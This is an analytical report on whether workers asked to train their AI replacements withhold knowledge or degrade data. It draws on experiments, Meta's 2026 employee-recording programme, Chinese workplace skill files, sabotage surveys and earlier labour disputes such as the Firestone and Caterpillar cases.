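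People also generally work harder and produce more when they think a task matters. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, including a 2013 study by Chandler and Kapelner, in which researchers told participants either that their work would be useful or that nobody would use it.

Nikolova and colleagues then tested whether AI can reduce that sense of purpose. They asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to rate three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but some participants read that an AI had written them and others that a human professional had. At the end, participants could add their own slogan.

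About 26% of participants volunteered a slogan for the campaign. The AI label lowered that share by 3.4 percentage points, mainly because of the Dutch participants, and made the task feel slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. In a 2025 experiment by Abel and Johnson, by contrast, people put more effort into a follow-up reading task after seeing text with an AI label. The two tasks are quite different, since writing a slogan was voluntary and creative. Neither result is much evidence about accuracy. Declining to write a slogan reduces how much help the campaign gets rather than how good that help is.

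### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combines the threat of replacement with a measure of data quality. Searches of the preprint literature found no randomized study in which researchers told annotators that their labels would train an AI to replace them and then checked those labels for accuracy, although one may exist elsewhere.

The outcome would not be hard to measure. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) describes an image-labeling experiment in which annotators who had clear rules and could earn a £3 bonus for accuracy got 86.7% of the labels right, compared with 74.9% for annotators with looser standards. The missing study could use a similar task, give everyone the same instructions and pay, and vary only what annotators know about the future of their job.

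Replacement has to cost the annotators something, so the researchers would need to offer several weeks of labelling at a better rate than people could earn elsewhere. For the first week, nobody would hear anything about AI, which would give the researchers a record of what each person can do. They would then randomly divide the annotators into three groups:

- The first learns that the labels will train a system that takes over this job as soon as it is accurate enough.
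- The second learns that the labels will train a system for some other purpose, and that the labelling job will continue.
- The third learns that only human researchers will use the labels, and that the job will continue.

The threat of replacement would explain any difference between the first two groups. Training an AI at all would explain any difference between the second and third, and the ultimatum game results suggest that this alone can change behaviour. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers would have to run separate labelling projects and actually end one of them.

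The pattern of mistakes would help show why the data got worse. The researchers could mix in gold questions, which are test items with known answers. An annotator who starts rushing and gets the hard items wrong is probably shirking. One who takes as long as before but misses easy items she got right in the first week may be sandbagging. If her wrong answers also consistently favour one label, that would be a sign of poisoning, though she might have misunderstood a rule. Offering a random half of each group a bonus for accuracy would show how much of the decline the annotators could reverse if they wanted to.

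Gold questions would miss withholding, so the researchers could ask every annotator to write a guide to the task, then compare each guide with a recording of the annotator at work. An annotator might, for example, always zoom in on one corner of the image but not mention this in her guide. People often can't explain their own skills, so the researchers would need to check whether annotators who expect to be replaced leave out more than the others.

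The researchers would also need to track who quits. If the angriest annotators leave when they hear about the replacement, the remaining labels could look as good as before even if the threat had a large effect. The researchers could also vary how much each person matters by truthfully telling some annotators that the system will learn from only a few people, and others that it will learn from hundreds. Under Cullen and colleagues' theory, annotators in the small groups have more reason to hold back.

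The study would have to be fairly large. A standard rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²,

where s is the standard deviation of accuracy between annotators and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If s is 10 percentage points, which is only a guess, 64 annotators per group would be enough to detect a five-point drop in accuracy, but a two-point drop would take 400. With about 100 people per group, as in the captioning experiment, the researchers would probably miss anything smaller than four points.

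## What have workers done when told to train a system?

In April 2026, when Meta was about to lay off a tenth of its workforce, it told its US employees that software on their work computers would record what they did to train AI. Unlike the participants in the experiments, these employees had real jobs to lose. But there was no control group, and outsiders know only about the reactions that reached a journalist. A petition is more likely to be reported than an employee quietly leaving a step out of a document.

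Besides withholding knowledge or corrupting the data, workers can protest, which does not change the data, or refuse to train the system, which means they provide no data.

### Meta's recordings

Meta's Model Capability Initiative captured employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on work-related apps and websites, along with occasional screenshots. According to a memo quoted in Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), Meta's models were bad at things like choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and staff could help "simply by doing their daily work". A spokesman said Meta would not use the recordings to assess anyone's performance.

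Employees had reason to expect the training to go beyond better handling of menus. In another memo that week, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. He wanted the agents to identify where a person had felt the need to step in and do better next time. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta also confirmed that week that it would cut about 8,000 people and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled. When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that there was no way to do so on a work laptop.

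Meta's staff mainly responded by protesting. The Jerusalem Post reported that they left flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on toilet paper dispensers, asking colleagues whether they wanted to work at the "Employee Data Extraction Factory". More than 1,600 people signed a petition. If 8,000 jobs were a tenth of the workforce, the signers were about 2% of all employees, though Meta was recording only those in the United States.

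Fear of replacement was one of several complaints Meta employees had about the company recording their computer use. The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* demands that Meta stop collecting "computer-use" data for AI training and complains that nobody had produced a completed privacy review. WIRED's *An Engineer's Post Protesting Laptop Surveillance Is Going Viral Inside Meta* (2026) quotes an engineer who objected to the invasion of privacy and to a world in which companies exploit people for training data. Other employees worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) says many employees believed the data would train systems meant to replace them. But a recorder that employees couldn't turn off would probably have caused an outcry even if Meta hadn't been cutting jobs.

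WIRED's sources said that some employees who didn't want to sign the petition resisted by repeatedly postponing the installation, despite a persistent notification.

*Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026) reports that on 2 June Meta began letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions. The memo announcing the change mentioned personal data, battery life and control over when the software ran. The programme's opponents still wanted Meta to scrap it entirely.

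A security failure stopped the programme. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* cites an internal notice that employee data in 45,000 tables had been open to anyone at the company. Meta halted the recording on 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). By mid-September the petition had more than 1,800 signatures and the programme was still suspended. Meta said that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

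This reporting contains no evidence that employees degraded the recordings. Meta has not explained how it used them or whether it trained any model on them, so outsiders cannot check. LeadDev quotes a commentator who predicted that people would obstruct the recording by moving their real computer use to other devices. The pauses could also have skewed the data unintentionally. Staff asked for them so they could do sensitive things in private, which would leave fewer examples of those tasks in the recordings.

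Cullen and colleagues' model gives little reason to expect sabotage by individuals at Meta. Nearly everyone there can use a dropdown menu, so if one employee deliberately clicked clumsily, the system would still learn from the others and she would only slow down her own work. Employees who wanted to keep the system from learning had to act together, for example through a petition. But people also sign petitions because they hate being watched, so the protest is a weak test of the theory.

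Meta may have wanted its models to learn more from employees than how to use menus. In a leaked recording, Mark Zuckerberg told staff that models learn from watching "really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire for this work. If he was right, contractors were a poor substitute for employees, so employees who acted together had some bargaining power.

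### Engineers who write training data

Besides the recording, Meta moved 30–50% of the engineers on core teams into an organization that produces training data, starting in late April, according to Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter about the software industry. About 6,500 people now work there. Some judge whether a website looks good, but the more common task takes skill. An engineer invents a problem for the AI, writes tests that check the solution, packages everything so it can run automatically, and then reads the code that several models produce and comments on it.

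Engineers doing this work have far more opportunity to hold back than workers whose screens are recorded, because they decide which problems the AI will practise on and what counts as solving them. Yet the engineers Orosz interviewed mostly described boredom. The tasks quickly became repetitive, and most people found it hard to stay motivated day after day.

Others were furious. Someone interrupted a livestream that thousands of employees could watch and asked the hosts to pass on an insult to an executive. Another employee said of the unit, "You have zero purpose in life all of a sudden" (WIRED, quoted in The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’*). Some tried to leave. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta’s self-inflicted resignation-wave* describes a senior engineer who started interviewing elsewhere after being forced to move to data labelling and decided to take a lower-paid offer from Google.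 Meta responded with a large grant of shares.

The data may get worse without anyone trying to spoil it if bored engineers do careless work or the most employable ones leave. No outsider has measured either effect. The engineers also had reasons to do the job well. They kept their salaries, and before the May layoffs Orosz speculated that people in data work might be safer than their former teammates. In June, Zuckerberg promised no more company-wide layoffs in 2026. An engineer might therefore see training the AI as a way to stay employed, at least for a while.

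Meta's performance targets could also have produced bad data. The company looked at how many tokens (chunks of text a model processes) each engineer used, so some engineers ran AI tools just to raise their count. Staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Meanwhile, Mann reports in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* that Meta was asking thousands of engineers to use its own coding agent every day to improve its models. If padded sessions ended up in that agent's training data, the models would have learned from work that nobody needed. It isn't known whether this happened, but if it did, workers would have spoiled data while trying to please their employer.

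### Workplace files in China

Chinese companies were more direct and asked employees to write down how they do their jobs. The result is a "skill", a file that describes a workflow in enough detail for an AI agent to look up and follow. Tangermann's *Chinese Workers Horrified as Bosses Direct Them to Train Their AI Replacements* summarizes MIT Technology Review's interviews with workers whose bosses wanted them to document their workflows so that agents could eventually automate some of their tasks.

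The practice became a public controversy because of colleague.skill, a free program that Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher in Shanghai, released on 30 March 2026. A user uploads a colleague's chat logs, weekly reports and other documents, and the program produces an agent that imitates how the person worked and wrote. Zhou built it in four hours. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) reports that he wanted to preserve the knowledge a company loses when someone leaves, while Tangermann describes the project as a joke prompted by layoffs. Within days, nearly 15,000 people had starred it (roughly, bookmarked it) on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026), Zhou was uncomfortable that people were using it to replace workers.

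A counter-tool appeared within a week. Hou attributes it to Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, and Tangermann describes what seems to be the same tool or a very similar one, made by a product manager named Koki Xu. An employee gives it a skill file and gets back a version that still looks professional but lacks the knowledge that made it useful. When China Daily tried it on advice about how to begin a feature article, the tool removed the specific advice and left only a remark that openings can take different forms. A second tool helps workers identify the skills that would be hardest to replace, such as critical judgment, so they can withhold those and hand over the standard procedures.

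Both tools help workers withhold knowledge. The rewritten advice about feature articles is true but useless, so an agent that followed it would write a bland opening rather than a wrong one. A manager who knows the trade would probably notice that the file contained nothing useful, but one who doesn't might accept it.

It isn't clear how many employees have used these tools at work. Caixin reports that the first one attracted more than 4 million views, which shows that the idea appealed to a lot of people. But people may watch a video about a tool because they find it funny, and someone who downloads the tool may never give the result to an employer. None of these accounts identifies an employee who submitted a hollowed-out file or a company that received one.

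Leaving useful detail out of a file also protects an employee less than it seems to. Colleague.skill works from chats and reports that the company may already have, so an agent built from her old messages could still contain much of her method even if she submits an empty file. To prevent that, she would have to start writing less down long before anyone asked for a file, which could make her look worse at her job. Deng told Hou this was unfair, because people who care about their work and write detailed reports make themselves the easiest to replace.

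### Deleted answers on Stack Overflow

The best-known case of people altering data to keep it from an AI company involved volunteers. In May 2024, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, agreed to give OpenAI access to its content. Some users responded by deleting their answers or replacing them with protest messages. Moderators restored the text and suspended some accounts.

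These users went further than the Meta employees, because they changed the data itself. But an AI developer can easily recognize a protest message left in place of an answer and filter it out. To poison the data, the users would have had to leave a plausible answer with a hidden mistake in it. The protest was also unlikely to keep much from OpenAI, since Stack Overflow had published copies of its users' answers for years under an open licence. It mostly hurt other programmers, who briefly couldn't find the answers they needed.

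Some of the Stack Overflow users objected to a company selling what they had given away. The users weren't defending jobs at Stack Overflow, although many presumably worked as programmers and could have worried about their own jobs. Their case is better evidence of how people react when they think someone has broken a bargain than of how employees behave when they expect to be replaced.

### What the sabotage surveys counted

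Surveys appear to show far more sabotage than the workplace cases do. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports two of the surveys, and *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (Human Resources Director, 2026) covers remarks about a third survey. Gans and Landry cite the fourth survey in the table, which is by Cullen, Li and Li.

| Survey | People asked | Main result | What it concerns |
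|---|---|---|---|
| Writer and Workplace Intelligence, April 2026 | 2,400 knowledge workers in the US, the UK and Europe, half of them senior executives | 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy | Mostly which AI tools people use or refuse |
| Software Finder, June 2026 | 1,005 US workers | Half said they were actively resisting new AI tools | Use of AI tools |
| Telus Health, September 2026 | No sample given | "A significant number" of staff are sabotaging AI strategy | AI strategy in general |
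| Cullen, Li and Li, 2026 | Full-time US workers | 91% named at least one way to limit the data their employer records | What workers could do, not what they have done |

Writer sells AI software to companies, so it has a commercial interest in how employees receive it. Lichtenberg lists the behaviours that counted as sabotage but doesn't give the wording of the question, which matters because "sabotage" covered very different things. They included refusing to use a mandatory tool, using an unapproved tool, perhaps because it was better, and putting confidential company information into a public chatbot. The last is a security risk, but it gives an AI company more data rather than less.

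Only one of the listed behaviours comes close to spoiling feedback. Some respondents said they had sandbagged, deliberately producing low-quality work to make AI look ineffective. A system trained on that work would learn from it. Lichtenberg gives no separate figure for these people, but he reports that 30% of those who admitted sabotage gave fear of losing their job to AI as their main reason. That is about 9% of all the employees, and it includes people who only refused to use a tool.

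Software Finder's respondents were also describing how they use AI. Of those who resisted it, 45% said they were afraid of becoming replaceable. Resisters earned about 20% less than people who embraced AI, but Lichtenberg thinks this is probably because managers and other well-paid people are more likely to adopt it. Another 13% admitted to pretending to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. This misleads the employer about how useful the tool is and may produce meaningless logs, though the person's own work may still be good.

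The Telus Health claim is even weaker. Jamie MacLennan, an executive at the company, which sells workplace health services, made it at one of its own events in Sydney. He blamed the sabotage on employers telling staff, especially younger ones, that AI would take their jobs. The claim came without a figure or a survey question, so it is unclear what he meant by sabotage.

The survey by Cullen, Li and Li is the most relevant of the four because it was about the data employers record. Workers most often chose to communicate off the record or to write less detailed documentation. Gans and Landry point out that neither has to reduce a worker's output, so their own model allows for obstruction. For example, a support agent can solve a customer's problem by phone just as well as in a recorded chat, but the call produces no data for training the system. Still, 91% is the share of people who could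 think of a way to limit the data, which doesn't show how many would do it.

Psychologists and management researchers have studied a related behaviour, knowledge hiding, which means deliberately withholding information that a colleague has asked for. Kim and Kim (2024), in *How artificial intelligence-induced job insecurity shapes knowledge dynamics*, surveyed employees of South Korean companies in several waves. Those who felt that AI threatened their jobs felt less safe speaking openly at work and reported hiding more knowledge. The link was weaker among people who were confident they could learn to use AI.

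Surveying the same people more than once helps a little in working out whether the insecurity or the hiding came first, but a badly run workplace could still cause both. The study also relies on people in one country reporting their own behaviour, and it looked at hiding from colleagues rather than from AI. Song and colleagues' participants were less willing to share their know-how with AI systems than with other professionals, so the study could understate how much people would keep from an AI. It could also reflect office rivalries that have nothing to do with AI.

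### Workers who cooperated

Many people have trained AI systems willingly, and pay is the most obvious reason. Nieman Lab interviewed journalists, some with more than a decade of experience, who worked for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. They were paid by the hour to write test prompts, label data and grade the accuracy and grammar of a model's answers. Software developers can get more than $100 an hour for the kind of task Meta assigned its engineers, according to Orosz.

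WIRED notes that AI companies have typically relied on volunteers, some of them paid, even for screen recordings. Volunteers have less reason to resent being recorded than workers whose employer installed the software without asking. People who would hate to be recorded also don't sign up, so the developer avoids most of the likely saboteurs without having to detect them. But the volunteers may not include the experts whose work the developer most wants to copy.

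Some people enjoy the work. One engineer in Meta's training-data organization told Orosz that it became interesting once he varied the technologies and set himself harder challenges. He also expected more ordinary software work after the training phase. Both probably helped, since a worker who doesn't believe the system will end his career has little reason to hold anything back. Katya also enjoyed her tasks at Mercor.

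Workers may also cooperate because they benefit from the system. An engineer at a cloud company in Seattle told Caixin that his team routinely turned its experience into skill files for reviewing code. If the team uses the files itself, leaving out an important check makes its own reviews worse. The incentive would change if the company gave the files to a cheaper team elsewhere.

A worker who is already leaving has less to protect. At a gaming media company in Shandong, an employee who had resigned agreed to let the company make a digital double of him. The double answers former colleagues' routine questions, organizes spreadsheets and sends calendar invitations. Someone at the company told Hou that it wasn't as smart as the real person. He may have kept things back, but it is just as likely that his chats and documents never contained everything he knew.

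Others cooperate because they have too much to lose by refusing. Xu Kejia, a Stanford student, joined a Chinese technology company as an intern to write animation scripts and found that her real task was teaching an AI to write like a human. This often took longer than writing the scripts herself. She remarked that people who train AI might make themselves obsolete, but she did the work. An intern who wants a good reference can't easily turn down her main task, and she has no permanent job there to defend. Chinese courts have begun to rule that adopting AI doesn't by itself justify changing someone's employment terms, which may reassure permanent staff more than interns.

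Most of Meta's employees didn't sign the petition and, as far as anyone has reported, did nothing to avoid the recording software. Some surely disliked it but kept quiet because layoffs were coming, and others may not have cared. They kept doing their jobs as usual while the software recorded them, which was all Meta had asked for.

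## What happened when workers faced replacement before AI?

Outsiders can't check whether resentment at Meta made its recordings worse. Some older disputes left better evidence, because the workers made tyres and construction machines that other people later tested, resold or sued over. Few of these workers had to teach whoever might replace them, so most of the cases only partly resemble AI training.

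### Working slowly on purpose

Employers tried to extract workers' knowledge long before they had software to do it. In the early 20th century, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers onto factory floors with stopwatches and notebooks to record every stage of every job. As Sarah O'Connor recounts in The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), his system then set each worker's tasks, methods and time limits. Workers hated losing their discretion, and strikes began where employers introduced the system.

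Taylor thought that workers almost everywhere went slowly on purpose, which he called soldiering, because they had worked out that it was best for them. In one of his examples, a twelve-year-old golf caddie taught a keener boy to lag behind his golfer. The caddies were paid by the hour, so hurrying reduced their pay, and the other boys would beat up anyone who went too fast. Taylor didn't consider this case very serious, because the employer knew about it and could easily stop it. A factory owner who doesn't know how long a job should take can't detect or stop slow work as easily.

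The sociologist Donald Roy observed soldiering from the inside, in a machine shop that paid by the piece, and published his findings in 1952. The machine operators held back production every day, in several ways. One was to stick to the "bogey", the group's informal ceiling on output.

Workers restricted their output even without a union, a practice Mathewson (1931) studied in *Restriction of output among unorganized workers*. According to Franke (1978), the Hawthorne researchers found that informal groups of workers at the manufacturer Western Electric held down the pace. But unions could make restricting output easier. St John (2025), in *Work Effort and the Shoe Trade*, argues that British shoe manufacturers in the 19th century knew too little about production and incentives to motivate their workers, who kept a lot of discretion over how hard they worked. The workers' unions hoped that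 limiting output would get them more pay for the same effort, and possibly create more jobs.

*Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016) points out that it is difficult to measure how much these workers held back. A manager can count a worker's output but can't observe how much more she could have produced.

Soldiering is closest to withholding, because the employer got sound parts but didn't learn how quickly people could make them. Workers usually wanted to protect their pay or avoid higher targets, and replacement was at most a distant threat. The factory cases are more useful as evidence that groups can coordinate. In Cullen and colleagues' model, one colleague who shares everything can make everyone else's concealment pointless. Factory workers could see who was going too fast and punish them, but an annotator can't do that if they work alone at home and don't know who else is on the project.

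### Tyres made during a dispute

In January 1994 the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone asked its unionized American workers to accept 30% lower pay for new employees and 12-hour shifts that rotated between day and night. Their contract expired in April, and workers at several sites, including a plant in Decatur, Illinois, went on strike in July. The company hired replacements and later said it would keep them permanently. The union gave up the strike in May 1995, but the strikers got their jobs back only gradually, and the two sides didn't settle on a contract until December 1996. In 2000, Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tyres because the tread could suddenly come off on the road.

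Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, examined whether the dispute made the tyres worse. They compared Decatur with two plants that made tyres of the same size but had much calmer labour relations, one in North Carolina and one in Quebec. They also compared tyres from 1994–96 with tyres from other years. Their estimate is the change at Decatur minus the change at the other plants over the same period, which removes permanent differences between the plants and anything that affected all of them at once.

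Tyres made at Decatur during the dispute were 9% of the total but about half of those that failed. After adjusting for the tyres' age and other factors, Krueger and Mas estimate that owners and victims filed about 4.4 times as many claims over these tyres as they would have without the dispute (an effect of 1.48 on a natural-log scale). Krueger and Mas attribute about 46 deaths to the extra defects.

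The difference also appeared in Firestone's laboratory, where engineers ran tyres under the same load, pressure and temperature at increasing speeds until they burst. Decatur tyres made during the dispute lasted 17 miles less than expected from the other results. They all still passed the standard for their speed rating.

Poor work by the replacement workers doesn't explain the timing of the complaints very well. Complaints were high for tyres made in the first half of 1994, when union members were still doing the work and the company was demanding concessions. They were fairly low for tyres made early in the strike and in early 1995, when the plant relied heavily on replacements. They were highest for tyres made from late 1995 to mid-1996, when many returning strikers worked beside the people who had taken their jobs. Krueger and Mas suspect that friction between the two groups, or the accumulated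 strain of the dispute, contributed. The Quebec plant, where the law bans replacement workers, also had a six-month strike beginning in late 1995, but the tyres made there did not get noticeably worse.

This doesn't prove that anyone deliberately built a bad tyre. Fatigue, carelessness or lax inspection could have caused the same failures. The company introduced 12-hour shifts during the strike, so they can't explain the problems in early 1994, but they could have contributed to later ones. The monthly pattern is also noisy, because Krueger and Mas had to estimate monthly production from annual figures. They caution against generalizing from one company, particularly since they could get the data only because the tyres had caused a scandal.

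The months when strikers and replacements worked together are the part of this case most like AI training, but the strikers' job was to build tyres, not to teach anyone. A faulty tyre can also kill a stranger, which probably deters sabotage more than the consequences of a wrong label would.

### Machines built without goodwill

Caterpillar, which makes construction equipment, had a longer dispute. Its contract with the United Auto Workers expired in 1991, and the union's members went six and a half years without a new one. They went on strike twice, and the company threatened to replace them permanently. Between the strikes, the union ran a work-to-rule campaign, in which members followed orders exactly and took no initiative.

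A construction machine lasts for years, so a defect that nobody notices at the factory can still lower its resale price. In *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production*, Mas (2007) used records of more than 48,000 machines sold at auction to track the price gap between American-made machines and foreign-made ones of the same model and production year, sold in the same year. American machines built in 1990 sold for almost 4% more than their foreign counterparts, while those built in 1991 sold for 2% less. The premium returned around the end of the dispute. On average, the dispute lowered the price of American machines by about 5%, and Mas estimates that the lost quality was worth at least $400 million.

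The result depends on comparing very similar machines. When Mas used a simpler method with looser matching, he found no drop. He thinks this is because Caterpillar made fewer machines in the United States during the dispute, which would have raised their price. But some American plants had no union, so 5% may understate the effect at the unionized plants.

During the second strike, from 1994 to 1995, office staff and temporary workers built some of the machines, so union members weren't responsible for the whole decline. But the discount had already begun with machines built in 1991.

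Working to rule, or doing only what the instructions require, is a good model for what a resentful expert could do to an AI system. A factory worker who does this can leave a bolt slightly loose or paint a part so thinly that it rusts early, without breaking any rule. A lawyer could likewise follow every instruction and still write a poor rubric for training an AI system.

Mas calculates that Caterpillar's labour savings from breaking with the union most likely exceeded the cost of the lower quality. An AI developer could similarly accept somewhat worse data if treating the workers better would cost more.

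### When the plant is going to close

Workers who know they will lose their jobs sometimes become more productive. The Swedish business economist Magnus Hansson studied ten manufacturing closures between 2002 and 2007, including a tyre factory, a glassworks and several steel plants. According to the Swedish Research Council's *Productivity rises when companies are facing closure* (2008), he found that productivity in all ten cases fell when management announced the closure, then rose once negotiations were over and everyone knew the terms. Researchers call this rise the closedown effect.

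Bergman and Wigblad (1999) found surprising productivity increases in four workplaces where closure was an open or hidden threat. They credit the workers' own initiative rather than fear. As managers lost interest in keeping the usual order, workers got more involved in how production ran. Hansson's interviews and observations are consistent with this explanation. Employees reorganized their work through many small changes, and people with no formal authority became leaders.

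Some of these workers may have known for years how to run the plant better but kept quiet because of the ratchet effect. Once the closure was certain, they no longer had to worry about later targets. That would explain part of the rise, though Hansson emphasizes the new freedom.

Häsänen, Hellgren and Hansson (2011) studied a closure that took 29 months, during which management kept productivity targets high. They argue that workers gradually accepted the closure and set new career goals, so that completing it became a step towards their next job.

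The main weakness of this research is how the cases were chosen. Researchers can only study a closure if the company lets them in, and a company that expects trouble has little reason to. Rydell and Wigblad, in *The Quest for CSR in Closedowns*, openly selected four "best practice" closures that turned out comparatively well for employees. Hansson also studied four closures where management gave workers no support, which is a tougher test. His doctoral thesis, *On closedowns*, reports a statistically significant rise in three of them. An earlier thesis, *From dusk till dawn*, seems to describe the same study but reports such a rise in every case. Even the lower count suggests that the effect doesn't depend on a generous employer, though four closures is a small sample.

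A much larger Swedish study, *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024), found that notice of a layoff lowers productivity. It used the fact that older and longer-serving workers in Sweden are entitled to longer notice, so two firms can lay off the same share of their staff but keep those workers employed for different lengths of time. If workers do less after getting notice, revenue per worker should fall further at the firm that keeps them longer.

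Cederlöf and colleagues estimate that workers on notice lose between about 28% and 46% of their productivity, with an average of 37%. At the average, output per worker would fall by 3.7% if a tenth of a firm's labour came from people on notice. They expect these workers to put in less effort and spend more time looking for another job, which amounts to shirking rather than sabotage. They also cite Alfitian and Vogelsang, who found that absences rise sharply around the time workers hear that they will lose their jobs.

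Both sets of findings could be right. Cederlöf and colleagues studied firms that gave notice to some of their employees, and Hansson thinks partial layoffs hurt productivity because they create conflict and leave people unsure of their future. Companies that introduce AI often cut some jobs and keep others, as Meta did, so their employees are probably more like the workers in partial layoffs than those in a closing plant. Neither group of researchers measured the quality of the workers' output.

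### Training a human successor

The closest parallel to training an AI replacement is training a human one. Production at the glassworks Hansson studied in Hammar moved to Limared, but his figures cover output at the closing plants, not how well their workers taught their replacements.

The best-known American case is Disney's. In June 2015, the New York Times reported that the company had laid off about 250 technology workers in Florida and that many of their replacements were immigrants on temporary visas brought in by an Indian outsourcing firm. Some of the laid-off workers spent their last three months documenting their work, then sitting next to their successors, and finally watching them take over. Disney offered a bonus of 10% of severance pay to those who stayed for 90 days and kept performing satisfactorily, which for many included training their replacements.

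Disney could check the handover in a way that AI developers often can't. If a successor was struggling in the last month, the company would find out while the departing employee could still lose her bonus. A human successor can also ask questions and notice when an explanation makes no sense. But an employee could keep quiet about a fault that would only appear after she had gone, when the company closed its accounts in December. The reporting shows that people went through with the training, but nobody measured how much they left out.

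### Why some cooperated and others did damage

Workers in both American disputes felt their employer had broken a bargain. A Caterpillar worker quoted by Mas recalled that throughout the 1980s the company had told workers to share their ideas and benefits with it, until "the whole thing was jerked out from under us". Someone who helped build an AI tool and then lost her job to it might say the same. But feeling unfairly treated doesn't predict damage on its own. Hansson's thesis reports that workers in closing plants felt this way too, and they still produced more.

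A more consistent difference is whether the conflict was still going on. At Decatur and Caterpillar, workers had no contract for years and could still hope to win a better one. In Hansson's closures, productivity fell during the negotiations and recovered afterward. These companies and countries are very different, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it is right, the worst time for an employer to ask workers to demonstrate tasks for an AI system is while they are still wondering who will be laid off.

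Advance notice gives workers time to find another job. In Cederlöf and colleagues' study, longer notice shortened workers' time out of work and led to better-paid jobs, though it somewhat reduced the employer's productivity. Rydell and Wigblad cite a warning that notice can also give workers a chance to commit sabotage or lead them to leave early. They report that loyalty seems high when a company combines long notice with practical help. Since they mostly studied companies that handled closures well, it's hard to know how often workers stay loyal elsewhere.

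The evidence on severance is weaker. Productivity rose in most of the closures where management offered no support, so generous terms can't be essential. Severance may do more to keep people at work until the end than to make them work well. Swedish firms sometimes used it instead to get workers to leave before the end of a long notice period.

Pride in the work probably helps explain why people in closing plants kept improving production, though nobody has separated its effect from that of their greater freedom. Pride doesn't protect quality when the employer demands something else. Some Firestone workers reportedly testified that they had been told to pierce tyre sidewalls with an awl to remove blisters. One of them said, "I protested it, but I done it."

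Finally, quality fell in ways that were hard to see. Mas argues that when a company demands wage concessions, workers will cut back most on effort that it can't easily monitor. At the auctions, independent appraisers rated Caterpillar's dispute-era machines only slightly lower, while buyers, who could draw on years of experience with the machines, paid about 5% less. A company that pays experts for rubrics or demonstrations has no resale market where it could learn of such defects, and may not discover what is missing until the trained system gets something wrong.

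## Is poor data from paid annotators sabotage or ordinary low effort?

Some paid annotators may submit bad data to harm a system that threatens their jobs. But the way companies organise annotation also gives annotators ordinary reasons to do poor work, and anyone looking for sabotage has to rule out those reasons first.

### Annotation work in 2026

Many annotators don't work directly for the company whose AI they train. The developer hires a data company, which may recruit through staffing firms. In 2025, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, who named 28 vendors. GlobalLogic alone used at least seven subcontractors. Mercor says it has about 30,000 professionals on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese account of Katya's work there.

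*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes a typical rating job done for OpenAI. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real conversation between a user and ChatGPT. She summarises what the user wanted, then rates and critiques several possible replies.

The workers in the survey earned a median of $15 an hour. Specialists can earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys. Rates for similar work also vary widely. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, Surge AI advertised $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026, while Volga Partners advertised $24. Hourly rates can overstate earnings because they often exclude time spent waiting for tasks. Two thirds of the surveyed workers waited at least three hours a week, and only 30% said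 their employer paid them for waiting.

The better-paid trainers include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates and people who also have full-time jobs, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Those with full-time jobs have the most to protect if the AI is learning the profession they work in.

Time limits give any worker a reason to rush. About 69% of the surveyed workers had a target time for each task, and more than half of these thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater at Telus, another vendor, described getting five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video was three hours long, with no pay for extra time. At $14 an hour, which other Telus raters reported earning, five minutes of work pays $1.17. Someone who spends ten minutes on the video therefore earns $7 an hour, and someone who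 watches all of a three-hour video earns 39 cents an hour.

The risk of suspension discourages rushing only to the extent that rushing makes suspension more likely. Suppose a rater works 29 hours a week, the median in the survey, and her tasks take twice the target time to do properly. Rushing would earn her $203 a week more than working carefully. A three-month suspension, like one that a contractor for the platform Outlier went through, would cost her about $5,300, or 26 weeks of that gain, so rushing pays only if it causes less than one extra suspension every six months or so. But careful workers also get suspended. In the survey, 86% said the standards for staying in good standing were unclear, and the Outlier contractor never learned the reason for the suspension.

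Annotators also make plenty of honest errors. Only 15% of the surveyed workers thought their training was highly effective, and one fact checker in Florida guessed that bad instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. The survey recruited people through social media and worker networks, so it may have attracted those with the most complaints.

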